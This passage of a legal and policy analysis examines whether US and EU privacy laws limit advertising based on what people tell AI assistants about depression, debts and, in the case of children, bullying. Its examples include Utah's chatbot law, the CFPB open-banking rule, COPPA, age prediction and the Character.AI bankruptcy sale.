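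The weak point is the definition of health data, which covers personal data that a company "uses to identify" a person's physical or mental health status. If an ad system groups people who respond to similar offers without recording that they are depressed, the company may claim that it has not identified anyone's health status. Washington's wording on inferences raises a similar difficulty, because it covers information that a company processes to associate a person with health data. It may be unclear whether either statute covers the unlabelled groupings that Nissenbaum worried about. The company's claim is much less convincing for the man's own message, because he stated his condition explicitly.

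**Utah.** A 2025 law on mental health chatbots, House Bill 452, bars a chatbot's supplier from using what users type to decide whether to show them an ad, which product or type of product to advertise, or how to present the ad. The only exception to the first restriction is an ad for the chatbot itself. The law makes no exception for consent. It restricts targeting based on the current chat as well as targeting based on profiles.

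The supplier may still show an ad that is not based on the conversation, provided the chatbot clearly labels it and discloses any business relationship behind it. The supplier may also recommend that a user see a licensed professional. With narrow exceptions, it may not sell or share a user's messages or identifiable health information. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

Of the three laws, Utah's has the most exact rule on how information may be used, but it covers the fewest services. A chatbot counts as a mental health chatbot only if it holds conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a therapist. In addition, either its supplier must present it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would have to believe that it can. OpenAI and Meta would surely say that their general assistants do not qualify.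 A user who has talked to one about his depression every night for a month might answer that it has behaved like a therapist throughout. If the companies are right, the law strongly protects a message about sertraline sent to a therapy app but does not protect the same message sent to the general assistant that most people use.

### Disclosure and internal use

The rules control different parts of the flow of information. The part a rule controls largely determines whether it restricts a company that targets ads without disclosing any information.

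| Rule | What it controls | Does it restrict internal ad targeting? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Sender and recipient, by their roles in health care | Yes, but only for providers, insurers and their contractors |
| GoodRx and BetterHelp orders | Recipient: no health information to third parties for ads | The bans do not, though the complaints called use without consent unfair |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | Recipient and transmission principle: acquisition needs authorisation | No |
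| California's wiretapping law | Transmission principle: no recording without consent | Probably not, if the user knows the company receives the message |
| California's purpose limitation | Transmission principle and use: what the consumer reasonably expects | In principle, but the Healthline case concerned disclosure |
| Washington's health data act | Type of information, transmission principle and use | Yes, unless the user opts in |
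| Maryland's privacy act | Type of information and use | Yes, whatever the user agrees to |
| Utah's chatbot law | Recipient and use | Yes, but only for mental health chatbots |

There are good reasons to treat disclosure more severely than internal use. After GoodRx sent Facebook a list of patients, it could not control what Facebook did with the list. Each new recipient can also lose the data, combine it with other records or pass it on. A company that keeps the message about sertraline in its own systems creates fewer of these risks, and it can delete the message if the man asks.

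But a ban on disclosure affects companies very unequally. To advertise to its users on Facebook, GoodRx had to send Facebook data, because Facebook owned the ad space. A company that owns both the assistant and the ad system can match users to the audience an advertiser describes without sending their health information to anyone. The ban is therefore least restrictive for the firms that hold the most conversations. It could also encourage a smaller chatbot company to sell itself to one of them, since a transfer that would be unlawful between separate companies may become internal use after the sale.

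Contextual integrity treats the adviser and the seller of advertising as separate recipients even when they share an owner. The Washington and Maryland laws reach a similar result by testing whether the new use is necessary for what the person requested. Both laws protect the information even if it stays within one company.

### Should an assistant carry any health ads?

Gross and van Kolfschooten argue in *Advertising to the distressed* that the conversations themselves make such advertising dangerous. They report that about 10% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users use it for emotional support, and that more than a million discuss subjects such as depression, psychosis and suicidal thoughts. These users may feel they are talking to a friend or therapist, but the company is not bound by a therapist's duty of confidentiality and earns more when it holds their attention.

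In their account, a system could infer from such chats that a user is a "stress reactor" or "receptive to emotional messaging", and advertisers could then reach him when he is least able to resist. Someone who discusses insomnia might see ads for sleep supplements or expensive therapy apps. Someone who discusses her body might see ads for cosmetic procedures or weight-loss programmes, which could worsen the distress that led her to write.

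The argument is strongest on timing, because a depressed person may judge an offer badly and is describing his state to the company that sells advertisers access to him. The evidence that companies already build such profiles is weaker. Gross and van Kolfschooten quote privacy policies from four chatbots, but the ChatGPT passage lists suppliers such as hosting and payment firms, and the Gemini passage covers information that does not identify anyone. Only the passage from Character.AI, a companion chatbot, plainly mentions tailored advertising. The psychological labels illustrate what a system could infer, and nobody has yet found them in an assistant's ad system.

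When it settled, BetterHelp said in a statement that it had used limited, encrypted information to show more relevant ads and reach people who might want its services, as large health providers routinely do. Common practice is a poor excuse for breaking a promise, but the argument about reaching people should be taken seriously. Many people with depression get no treatment. Some do not know that online therapy exists, that a nearby clinic has openings, or that they could pay less for a prescription. An ad that led one of them to a competent therapist could do more good than many privacy rules, and a blanket ban on health ads would block that ad too.

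Much ordinary health commerce causes little concern. Someone who asks an assistant to compare blood pressure monitors is asking about products, so an ad for another monitor is close to the purpose of the conversation. The company can show it without storing anything or inferring an illness. The exemption in the GoodRx order allows roughly this kind of advertising, which would cause few of the harms that Gross and van Kolfschooten describe.

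The argument that ads help people find care is weaker when a man has told the assistant he is depressed, because the assistant can tell him about treatment without an ad. Utah's law allows the assistant to recommend treatment but bans ads based on what he typed. The assistant can base an unpaid recommendation on his needs and income, whereas an ad's placement in an auction depends partly on how much a clinic will pay. An advertiser may know of a service that the assistant doesn't, but it could give the assistant that information without buying an ad beside his message.

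His actual question also shows how a relevant ad can do harm. He asked whether sertraline would make him gain weight, so a weight-loss company would be an obvious bidder. Its ad could persuade him that weight gain is likely and put him off a medicine his doctor thinks he needs. OpenAI's rule on personal health would probably keep ads out of that conversation. But OpenAI could remember that he worries about his weight, and in most of the United States no health privacy statute clearly stops it from using that worry to choose an ad the following week.

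## Money troubles and American financial privacy law

Suppose a tenant tells an AI assistant that she owes $6,000 on two credit cards and that her rent is late, then asks which to pay first. An ad system could infer that she is short of money and show her an ad for a budgeting app. It could also advertise a personal loan at 14% a year, which would let her pay off cards that charge 24%, or a payday loan, which costs $15 for every $100 borrowed and is due in two weeks.

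The personal loan would save her about $600 in interest over a year if her debt stayed the same. If she instead borrowed $500 from the payday lender for the rent and kept renewing the loan for twelve weeks, she would pay $450 in fees and still owe the $500. Many states cap interest rates or ban payday loans, but those laws do not regulate the inference that led to her being shown the offer.

### What banks owe their customers

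The main federal law on financial privacy, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, applies to financial institutions, which are companies whose business is a financial activity such as lending or insurance. Before a bank gives a customer's nonpublic information to an unaffiliated company, it must generally notify her and let her refuse. The Act does not require the bank to offer this choice before sharing with affiliates, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as companies under common control. It also generally does not stop a bank from using the information for its own marketing.

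Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the tenant can usually stop her bank from telling an outside lender about her card debt by opting out. She has no such right when she types the same figures into an ordinary assistant, because the company that runs it is not a financial institution. HIPAA leaves a similar gap for health information, but where it applies, it requires a patient's authorisation for marketing, not just a chance to opt out.

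An assistant company may come under the Act once it connects to bank accounts. The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA 1033 NPRM Summary* quotes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as saying that "all or most" companies receiving bank data through official connections are subject to the Act's security rules. Those rules would require the company to protect the tenant's records but would not stop it from using them to choose her ads.

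### When an inference becomes a credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is stricter, but it applies only to consumer reports. A consumer report is a communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on matters such as a person's creditworthiness or way of living, and that helps somebody decide whether that person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things. A consumer reporting agency is any business, such as the credit bureau Experian, that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for a fee in order to supply reports to others.

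The Fair Credit Reporting Act does not allow a company to obtain consumer reports just to advertise. It makes an exception for prescreening, in which a lender asks a credit bureau for a list of people who meet its criteria, such as no missed payments in two years. The lender must make each of them a firm offer of credit, which it has to honour if they still meet the criteria. It must also tell them that it used their credit information and how to opt out of prescreening, and the bureau must leave out anyone who has already opted out. An ordinary loan ad would not qualify, because it only invites people to apply.

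In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the credit bureau Trans Union had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act by selling marketing lists drawn from its credit files. A marketing list can therefore be a consumer report, so an assistant company that infers creditworthiness for lenders might become a consumer reporting agency.

The definition is broad enough to make this plausible. Late rent bears on creditworthiness, and lenders would be paying the company to evaluate it. The company might not need to send lenders a file. Suppose it showed a loan ad only to users whose inferred risk of default was below the lender's limit. The lender would know that anyone who arrived through the ad was below the limit, and if it offered those visitors a better rate, it would be using the company's assessment to decide eligibility.

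The company would argue that it collects conversations to answer questions, not to supply consumer reports. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a business is a consumer reporting agency only if it specifically intends to supply such reports. Thomson Reuters had forbidden customers to use its data for eligibility decisions, and an assistant company could put the same ban in its advertising terms. The Act also excludes a company's reports of its own transactions or experiences with a person, but this probably doesn't cover what the tenant says about her debts to others.

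The company has the better argument for ordinary advertising, because the lender will use a credit bureau's report to decide on the tenant's application. But if the company scores users to a lender's specification and the lender relies on the score, the tenant has the better argument. She would then have the right to see her file and dispute mistakes in it.

In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a much wider definition of a consumer reporting agency, which would generally have included any company that sold data about a person's income or debt payments, whatever the buyer wanted it for. The proposal also covered agencies that used their reports to target ads for an advertiser without giving the advertiser any data. The Network Advertising Initiative (2025), a trade association, responded that data-driven business plays an important role. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

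A narrower rule under the Act covers companies with the same owner. If one company gives another information about a consumer's eligibility, the recipient generally cannot use it to market its products to her until she has had a chance to opt out. The CFPB rule includes information that an affiliate places in a common database. But it applies only between companies, so it does not cover a single company that runs both an assistant and an ad system.

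### Discrimination and exploitation

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors from discriminating by race, sex, religion, age and several other traits. Being short of money is not one of them, so a lender may turn the tenant down because she owes too much. But the Act does protect people whose income comes from public assistance, which the CFPB's official commentary takes to include unemployment benefits. A lender would therefore risk breaking the Act if it had its best offers withheld from people who mention such benefits, although it could lawfully avoid people with large debts.

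The Fair Housing Act gives similar protection in housing and mortgages, and it also applies to companies that publish housing ads. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the act, alleging, among other things, that Meta's software relied on traits such as race and sex to decide which members of an advertiser's chosen audience would see a housing ad. On this theory, an ad system can discriminate even when the advertiser has chosen its audience fairly.

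Meta settled and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act. It withdrew a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also built a system that compares the people eligible to see a housing ad with those who see it, and corrects differences by sex and estimated race. Under targets agreed in January 2023, the difference by sex had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of larger housing ads, and the difference by estimated race had to be 10% or less for 81%. Court oversight was due to end in June 2026.

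An assistant company could copy this system and still concentrate payday loan ads on people in debt, because the system does not correct for income. For the same reason, the finding that simulated ChatGPT users from poorer areas saw more ads is not evidence of a violation by itself. The remedy also intrudes on privacy, since Meta has to estimate users' race to measure the differences. Federal enforcement has weakened too. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based only on a practice's unequal effects.

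The federal law best suited to the payday ad is the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010. It bans abusive practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a person's inability to protect her interests. The ban applies to lenders and their service providers, but not to companies that only sell advertising time or space. In 2022 the CFPB said that companies that help choose an ad's audience do more than sell space. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statute has not changed, and state attorneys general can still make that argument.

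### The open-banking rule

The CFPB's open-banking rule of October 2024 contains the clearest federal limit on advertising based on financial data. It implements section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which lets people obtain their account data. Under the rule, they can direct a bank to send the data to a company they choose. The rule covers deposit accounts and credit cards, according to the law firm McGlinchey (2025).

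The receiving company may collect, use and keep the data only as far as is reasonably necessary for the product the consumer requested. According to the CFPB's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations*, targeted advertising, cross-selling and the sale of data are neither part of "any other product or service" nor reasonably necessary to provide one. If the tenant linked her bank account for help with a payment plan, the company could look at her overdraft fees to advise her, but not to choose an ad on any screen.

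This is a use rule, and it comes close to enforcing the transmission principle "only to answer my question". Its weakness is that it covers data sent by the bank but not what users type. The ad system could not use the tenant's card balance if her bank sent it, but it could if she typed the balance herself.

IAB (2024), an advertising trade body, objected that the proposed version would forbid secondary uses even with the consumer's consent, and that Congress had not given the CFPB that power. In its explanation of the final rule, the CFPB argued that consumers should be able to trust that the company is acting on their behalf. The word "other" also leaves some room for offers. If the tenant signed up for a service that finds cheaper loans, the recommendations would be the product she requested.

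Banks sued as soon as the CFPB issued the rule. The bureau later decided to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing it in the meantime. The text remains in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026) reported on 5 August that the Trump administration was reviewing a replacement proposal.

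PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the bureau was moving to let banks charge companies for access to the data. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* reports that experts expected either banks or financial technology firms to sue, depending on the fees. Because most of the dispute is about fees, the advertising limit could disappear without much public argument. McGlinchey notes that if a court struck down the rule, its limits on which accounts and data banks must share would also disappear. People would keep their statutory right of access but lose the rule's limit on advertising.

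The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act may provide a partial substitute. A company that receives customer data from a bank under some of the Act's exceptions may use it only for the purpose that justified the transfer, not for its own marketing. It is unclear how far this restriction applies when the customer directs the transfer.

### Assistants connected to bank accounts

OpenAI launched a personal finance feature for ChatGPT's Pro subscribers in May 2026. American users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans can now use it, according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*. They can link bank accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions, and can separately link their Experian credit report. ChatGPT can then see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but cannot move money.

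ChatGPT shows ads on the Free and Go plans, so the same account can now hold a person's bank records and carry advertising. In May The Next Web asked whether people should connect a bank account to "a chatbot that also shows me ads". OpenAI has not specifically addressed the ads. Its help page for Finances does not mention advertising, and its page about ads does not mention linked accounts. OpenAI says "financial memories" are used specifically for financial conversations, which suggests they are separate from ad personalisation. But it also lists "past chats and memory" among the sources for personalised ads, without making an exception.

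When personalisation is on, OpenAI can use ChatGPT's personalised answers in the current chat to choose ads, so the ad system may receive details from a user's bank records even if it cannot read the records themselves. A sample answer in OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) mentions a $110,000 salary and about $1,620 spent on dining and drinks since February. OpenAI's exclusion for serious financial hardship should keep ads out of a chat about late rent, but a chat about saving a little more each month could well be eligible for ads.

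The tenant's credit report has better protection. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a company use a consumer report only for a permitted purpose for which it obtained the report, so OpenAI could not use her Experian file to choose ads unless her authorisation covered that. If she disconnects her accounts, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but the details remain in her old conversations and financial memories until she deletes those too.

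Anthropic introduced Claude Personal Finance in November 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. Keverenge (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, reports that the service uses read-only connections through Plaid and can analyse up to two years of transactions. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026), the service tracks spending but has fewer investment and credit features than ChatGPT's version. Keverenge adds that Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet. Google told the Japanese working group that it does not use Gemini chats for targeted ads, but its answer did not cover payment records.

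### Passwords are sensitive, but debts are not

State privacy laws fill less of the gap than InfoTrust's *Consumer Financial Data in Advertising* suggests. It counts 19 comprehensive state laws and says that nearly all of them treat personal financial data as sensitive, but Virginia, Colorado, Texas and Maryland do not list financial data at all. California's list covers an account log-in or card number together with the code or password that gives access to the account, and Connecticut added a similar category in July 2026.

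The financial entries on these lists mainly protect people from theft. They cover information a thief could use to empty an account, such as a password, but not the fact that the account's owner is behind on her rent. New Jersey may be an exception because its law protects "financial information, which shall include" account credentials, and a court might read that phrase to cover debts.

The general right to opt out of targeted advertising doesn't help the tenant much either. Most state laws define targeted advertising as ads based on a person's activity on other companies' websites or apps, so the right doesn't cover ads that an assistant company chooses using its own chats. InfoTrust also points to a loophole in many state laws, which exempt financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. An assistant company could try to claim this exemption if linking to bank accounts made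 it a financial institution under the Act.

### Should advertisers be able to target hardship?

The strongest reason to bar the inference "short of money" is that the worst offer for the borrower may be the most profitable for the lender. In the tenant's case, the payday lender would collect $450 in twelve weeks on a loan of $500. The personal lender would collect about $194 in interest over the same period on a loan twelve times as large. Defaults would reduce the payday lender's profit, but the lender could still afford to bid high to advertise to her. She is most likely to accept the loan when her rent is late.

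Lenders can fairly reply that people in debt have the most to gain from cheaper credit. The tenant may not know that she could replace her card debt with a loan at 14%, and without an ad she may keep paying 24%. The Next Web cites research by Plaid in which 64% of consumers who had used AI for their finances said it made them better at evaluating financial products. Plaid has an interest in that result, which concerns AI help in general rather than ads. The assistant can explain refinancing in its answer without showing an ad.

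Offers matched to people's finances can also mislead them. In 2022 the FTC alleged that Credit Karma, a credit-monitoring service owned by the software company Intuit, had told people they were "pre-approved" for credit. For many of the offers, lenders turned down almost a third of those who applied. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million. OpenAI plans to work with Intuit so that users can get a credit card recommendation, see their odds of approval and apply inside ChatGPT.

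A company could keep much of the benefit by showing ads in response to requests for credit but not to signs of hardship. If the tenant asked to compare personal loans, the company could show her a loan ad without inferring anything about her troubles. It could show the budgeting app's ad to everybody. Some people who never think to ask about refinancing would miss a good offer, though fewer would if the assistant raised the subject itself.

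A ban on inferring that someone is short of money would have to cover all inferences about ability to repay, whether favorable or unfavorable. Otherwise, if the ad system could still identify reliable borrowers, good lenders would bid for them and payday lenders could bid for everyone else, including the tenant. Under the broader ban, lenders would pay to reach more people they would refuse, but they could let anyone who clicked check her rate with a soft inquiry, a credit check that does not affect her score.

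## Children's conversations and age-based rules

Suppose a ten-year-old boy uses his mother's account on a free AI assistant to get help with fractions. After a few questions, he says that the boys in his class laugh at his shoes and that he doesn't want to go to school tomorrow. An ad system could infer that the user wants new trainers. It could also infer that the user is a child, that other children are bullying him, and that his family may be short of money.

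Whether health and financial privacy laws apply depends mostly on what the information is about or what kind of company holds it. Age-based laws protect almost anything a young person writes, even a message about shoes, so nobody has to decide whether the subject is sensitive. These laws are hard to apply because the company has to know which users are young.

### What COPPA requires

The main American law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which protects children under 13. Under the FTC's COPPA rule, a company must notify parents and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information. It must make reasonable efforts to check that the person consenting is the parent, for example through a signed form, a card payment or a video call. Parents can later see the information the company holds about their child,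 have it deleted and refuse further use.

The rule covers services that target children, and other services only if they have actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from a child. To decide whether a service targets children, the FTC considers factors such as its subject matter, its use of animated characters and evidence about its audience. A general assistant would probably not count as targeting children, but a companion app full of cartoon characters might.

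COPPA has looser rules for ads based on the content a child is currently viewing. A children's website can collect a persistent identifier, such as a number in a cookie, without asking parents if it collects no other personal information and uses the identifier only to support its "internal operations". The definitions in the eCFR count contextual advertising as one of these operations, but not behavioural advertising or building a profile of an individual. A cartoon website can therefore show a toy ad beside a cartoon without a parent's consent.

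This exception would not cover the boy's chat. What a child reveals about himself becomes personal information once the company combines it with an identifier, and an assistant normally stores messages with the user's account. If COPPA applied, the company would need a parent's consent to collect the message, even if it showed no ads.

Another exception closely matches the transmission principle "only to answer my question". A company may collect a recording of a child's voice without prior consent to respond to the child's specific request. It must collect no other personal information, use the recording for nothing else, disclose it to nobody and delete it immediately afterwards. The exception covers only audio files.

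### The 2025 amendments

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended these requirements, effective 23 June 2025, and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, which matters for assistants that children talk to aloud. Companies must also tell parents how long they keep children's data.

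The most important change for advertising is that a company now needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Parents could already let a company collect and use the information without letting it pass the information on. The company must now also tell the parent which third parties, or what kinds, will receive the information and why.

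The rule gives parents a separate choice only about disclosure to third parties. The FTC's summary, which describes opt-in consent for "targeted advertising and other disclosures to third parties", could suggest that this choice covers all targeted ads. A company that runs both the assistant and the ad system can use the boy's message to choose an ad without any third party receiving the message. It would still need a parent's consent to this use, but could ask for it together with consent to answer his questions.

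COPPA also forbids a company to make a child disclose more than an activity reasonably requires. This doesn't clearly help, because the assistant needs the boy's messages to answer him, and the rule doesn't limit what the company does with them afterwards. COPPA protects parents better against later changes. A company that had their consent to run an assistant without ads would have to ask again before using children's chats for advertising, whereas Meta only had to notify adults when it made that change for them.

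### A child on a parent's account

The boy's mother gave her own age when she opened the account, so the company will say it does not know that a child is using the account. The rule's definitions do not explain what counts as actual knowledge. If he writes "I'm ten" and only the company's software processes the statement, it is unclear whether that alone means the company knows his age.

The company could argue that it does not know a user is ten, because people also write "I'm ten" in stories and jokes, and a parent may type a question on a child's behalf. This argument is weaker if the company's ad system used the same message to choose an ad for children's trainers. It is weaker still if the assistant saved a memory that the user is ten, because the company then has a record of the user's age.

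If the company does not know, none of COPPA's protections apply. On ChatGPT, the mother's account would be eligible for ads, and OpenAI might treat the boy's unhappiness as a passing reference in a chat about fractions. With personalisation on, his remark could also lead to his mother repeatedly seeing ads for trainers later, and she might not know why.

### What parents consider acceptable

Contextual integrity can help test whether a law matches the norms of the people it affects. Apthorpe, Varghese and Feamster (2019), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation*, surveyed American parents of children under 13 about internet-connected toys and other children's devices. They generated 1,056 information flows by combining five devices, twelve types of information, two recipients and a set of transmission principles. In one flow, a smart doll sends a child's frequently asked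 questions to its manufacturer if the owner has given verifiable consent.

The researchers took most of the transmission principles from the FTC's guide to complying with COPPA, and included flows with no condition as controls. Each parent rated 33 flows, all involving the same device and type of information, on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The researchers received 296 responses and excluded 101, 85 of them because the person failed an attention check, which left 195.

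Parents generally found information flows acceptable with a condition from COPPA and unacceptable without one, rating the same flows 0.73 points higher on average when a condition was included. They rated conditions about notice and consent 0.43 points higher than those about confidentiality and security. But "if its privacy policy permits it" scored 0.53 points below the other notice and consent conditions. An assistant company that uses its privacy policy to justify advertising is therefore relying on a condition that parents trust relatively little.

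Advertising was the main exception to parents' general approval. They gave negative average ratings to nearly all flows in which the company used the information "to serve contextual ads". COPPA is largely consistent with these ratings, because its advertising exception covers only identifiers, while the survey asked about information such as sleeping habits and recordings of the child.

The result is less useful for choosing between ads based on the current chat and ads based on a profile, because the survey did not ask about profile-based ads. Some parents may also not have known what the industry means by "contextual", which Apthorpe and colleagues themselves explain as "targeted". The safest reading is that parents disliked the use of their children's information for advertising.

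Only about six parents rated each flow, so the averages across many flows are much more reliable than any single score. The sample included too many women and people with high incomes to represent American parents, and the researchers did not ask children for their views. Parents also buy and set up toys, whereas a child can open an assistant alone. Parents who had heard of COPPA rated all flows 0.75 points higher than those who had not, which worried the researchers because violations are common. COPPA could similarly reassure the boy's mother, even though it probably does not protect him when he uses her account.

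### Rules for teenagers

COPPA protects children only until they turn 13. In the European Union, Article 28 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are under 18, even with consent. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health, finances, interests or behaviour. The definition doesn't require a stored profile, so the ban could cover an ad based only on the current chat if the system first judged that the teenager was anxious or poor.

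The ban's main weakness for assistants is that it may not cover private chats with them. It applies to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store users' content and disseminate it to the public at their request, as Instagram does.

New York has one of the strictest state laws in the US on how companies use teenagers' data. Its Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, lets a company process data about someone aged 13 to 17 only with informed consent or where strictly necessary for listed purposes, such as providing what the teenager asked for. The listed purposes include a company's internal operations, but the Act excludes advertising from these. A request for consent must explain that the processing is not strictly necessary and that the teenager can refuse and still use the service.

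| Law | Age | When it applies | Ads based on a company's own chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Under 13 | The service targets children, or the company has actual knowledge | Need a parent's consent |
| EU Digital Services Act | Under 18 | The platform is reasonably certain of the user's age | Banned if based on profiling, but only on online platforms |
| New York Child Data Protection Act | Under 18, with COPPA's rules for under-13s | The service mainly targets minors, or the company has actual knowledge | Need the teenager's consent from age 13 |
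| California Consumer Privacy Act | Under 16 | The company knows or wilfully disregards the user's age | The age rule covers sale and sharing with other companies |
| Maryland Online Data Privacy Act | Under 18 | The company knew or should have known | The age rule covers ads based on activity on other companies' services |

Maryland gives younger children more protection by treating the data of a child under 13 as sensitive. A company that knows or has reason to know the user's age may use that data only where strictly necessary for the service. "Reason to know" would also be easier to prove than actual knowledge if a child had written that he was ten.

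Laws on companion chatbots mostly address dangers other than advertising. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. The law does not stop the company from using the minor's conversations to choose ads.

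Several states' chatbot safety laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale of over 21 million private* (2026). Congress could override such laws. In a letter described in the California Attorney General's *Don’t Call It Kids’ Safety if Kids Aren’t Safe* (2026), 44 attorneys general opposed the KIDS Act, a federal bill that would replace many state chatbot rules with standards they consider ineffective.

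### The FTC's questions about companion chatbots

The FTC's September 2025 inquiry could fill some gaps in what outsiders know about young users. The FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI. It used its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. Its definition of a companion includes software that simulates human communication by offering advice or entertainment, so general assistants can qualify.

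In its *ORDER TO FILE A SPECIAL REPORT*, the FTC asked each company to describe every way it makes or plans to make money from an AI companion, including ads and the use or sale of user data, and any link it had found between revenue and engagement. Companies also had to report monthly revenue by source for each age group, with separate figures for children under 13, teenagers and young adults. These figures would show how much each company earns from young users, whom it has the most reason to protect.

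The FTC also asked what inferences companies draw from conversations, why they draw them, and which third parties receive them. It asked which age checks each company had considered and rejected, and what the company does when a message suggests that the user may be a child. The answers could help settle what a company knows when a child states his age in a conversation.

Companies had 45 days to respond after receiving the order. Because the FTC may report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, a public report might not show what any one company does.

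### Predicting age from conversations

OpenAI goes further than most of these laws by showing no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It identifies them using the age on the account and, where available, a model that predicts age. OpenAI says the model uses stated age, how long the account has existed, typical times of use, patterns of use over time, and the general topics a person discusses.

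The last of these signals means that OpenAI must analyse conversations to decide which ones to keep away from advertisers. A stated age is easy to fake, and a fourteen-year-old who claims to be twenty will leave few clues to his age outside his conversations. OpenAI doesn't yet know which conversations are children's, so its software has to examine adults' conversations too.

A model that predicts which users are under 18 will miss some minors and wrongly flag some adults. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 100,000 of a service's million users are under 18, and that the model flags 90% of them and 5% of adults. It would miss 10,000 minors and wrongly flag 45,000 adults, so a third of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. If the company raised the threshold for flagging, so that the model flagged only 75% of minors and 2% of adults, it would miss 25,000 minors and wrongly flag 18,000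 adults.

If age prediction fails to identify a teenager as a minor, he sees ads, and the company may use what he wrote to choose them. He may also lose other protections that depend on the prediction. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor sees no ads, but she could lose access to some features and have to prove her age with a selfie or an identity document. A teacher who spends her evenings asking about school projects might be more likely than other adults to be flagged. The company loses advertising revenue whenever it flags someone, so it has a financial reason to prefer missing minors to wrongly flagging adults.

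Even an accurate model would have difficulty detecting the boy on his mother's account. OpenAI predicts an age for each account, and most of the signals from this one would come from his mother. ChatGPT also shows some ads to people who have not logged in, so there is no account to assess. OpenAI says that these ads are suitable for all audiences, which limits what a child might see but does not stop OpenAI from using what the child has just typed.

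A rule could limit the use of age predictions to protecting minors. The model would send the ad system only a yes or no on whether the account may receive ads, and the company would delete the topic scores used to produce that answer. The ad system could not receive the exact age estimate, because an estimate of about nineteen, for example, would be useful to advertisers.

This rule would matter most to adults who have turned off personalisation. OpenAI promises not to use their other chats to choose ads, but it still analyses their behaviour over time to predict their age. Without the rule, it could use the same analysis as an advertising profile. OpenAI's help page on ads does not say whether the company keeps the two uses separate, and outsiders could not easily check.

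Some ways of determining a user's age would require less reading of conversations. The FTC noted that information about a visitor's age from a reliable third-party platform is not personal information collected from a child. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 similarly has a device's operating system give apps only the user's age bracket, which is one of four. An assistant could then withhold ads from a fifteen-year-old without analyzing his chats, though a child using his mother's phone would still appear to be an adult. Under Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms need not process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor.

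Suppose a girl tells ChatGPT about an eating disorder at 16. When she turns 18, her account becomes eligible for ads, and if she has personalisation on, OpenAI can use her past chats and memories to personalise them. Its help page lists no exception for what people wrote as minors. A rule against showing ads to minors is a placement rule based on the user's current age. Protecting what she wrote at 16 after she turns 18 also requires a use rule.

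### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, which tested whether any of these limits still apply after a change of owner. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company had stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, but it still held their earlier conversations.

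American bankruptcy law restricts a company's sale of personal information if its privacy policy forbids transferring it. The sale must be consistent with the policy, or the court must approve the sale after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The law looks to the policy in effect on the day the company files for bankruptcy, so a company that once promised never to sell data can weaken the protection by changing its policy before filing.

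Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer of user data. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that 39 states, the District of Columbia and the Justice Department's bankruptcy official asked for an ombudsman. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. A week later the company filed a standard contract for buyers. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the contract included none of the nine conditions the states had set for any buyer of the platform and its users' data.

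The first bidder for the app and its data was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. The company was incorporated on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

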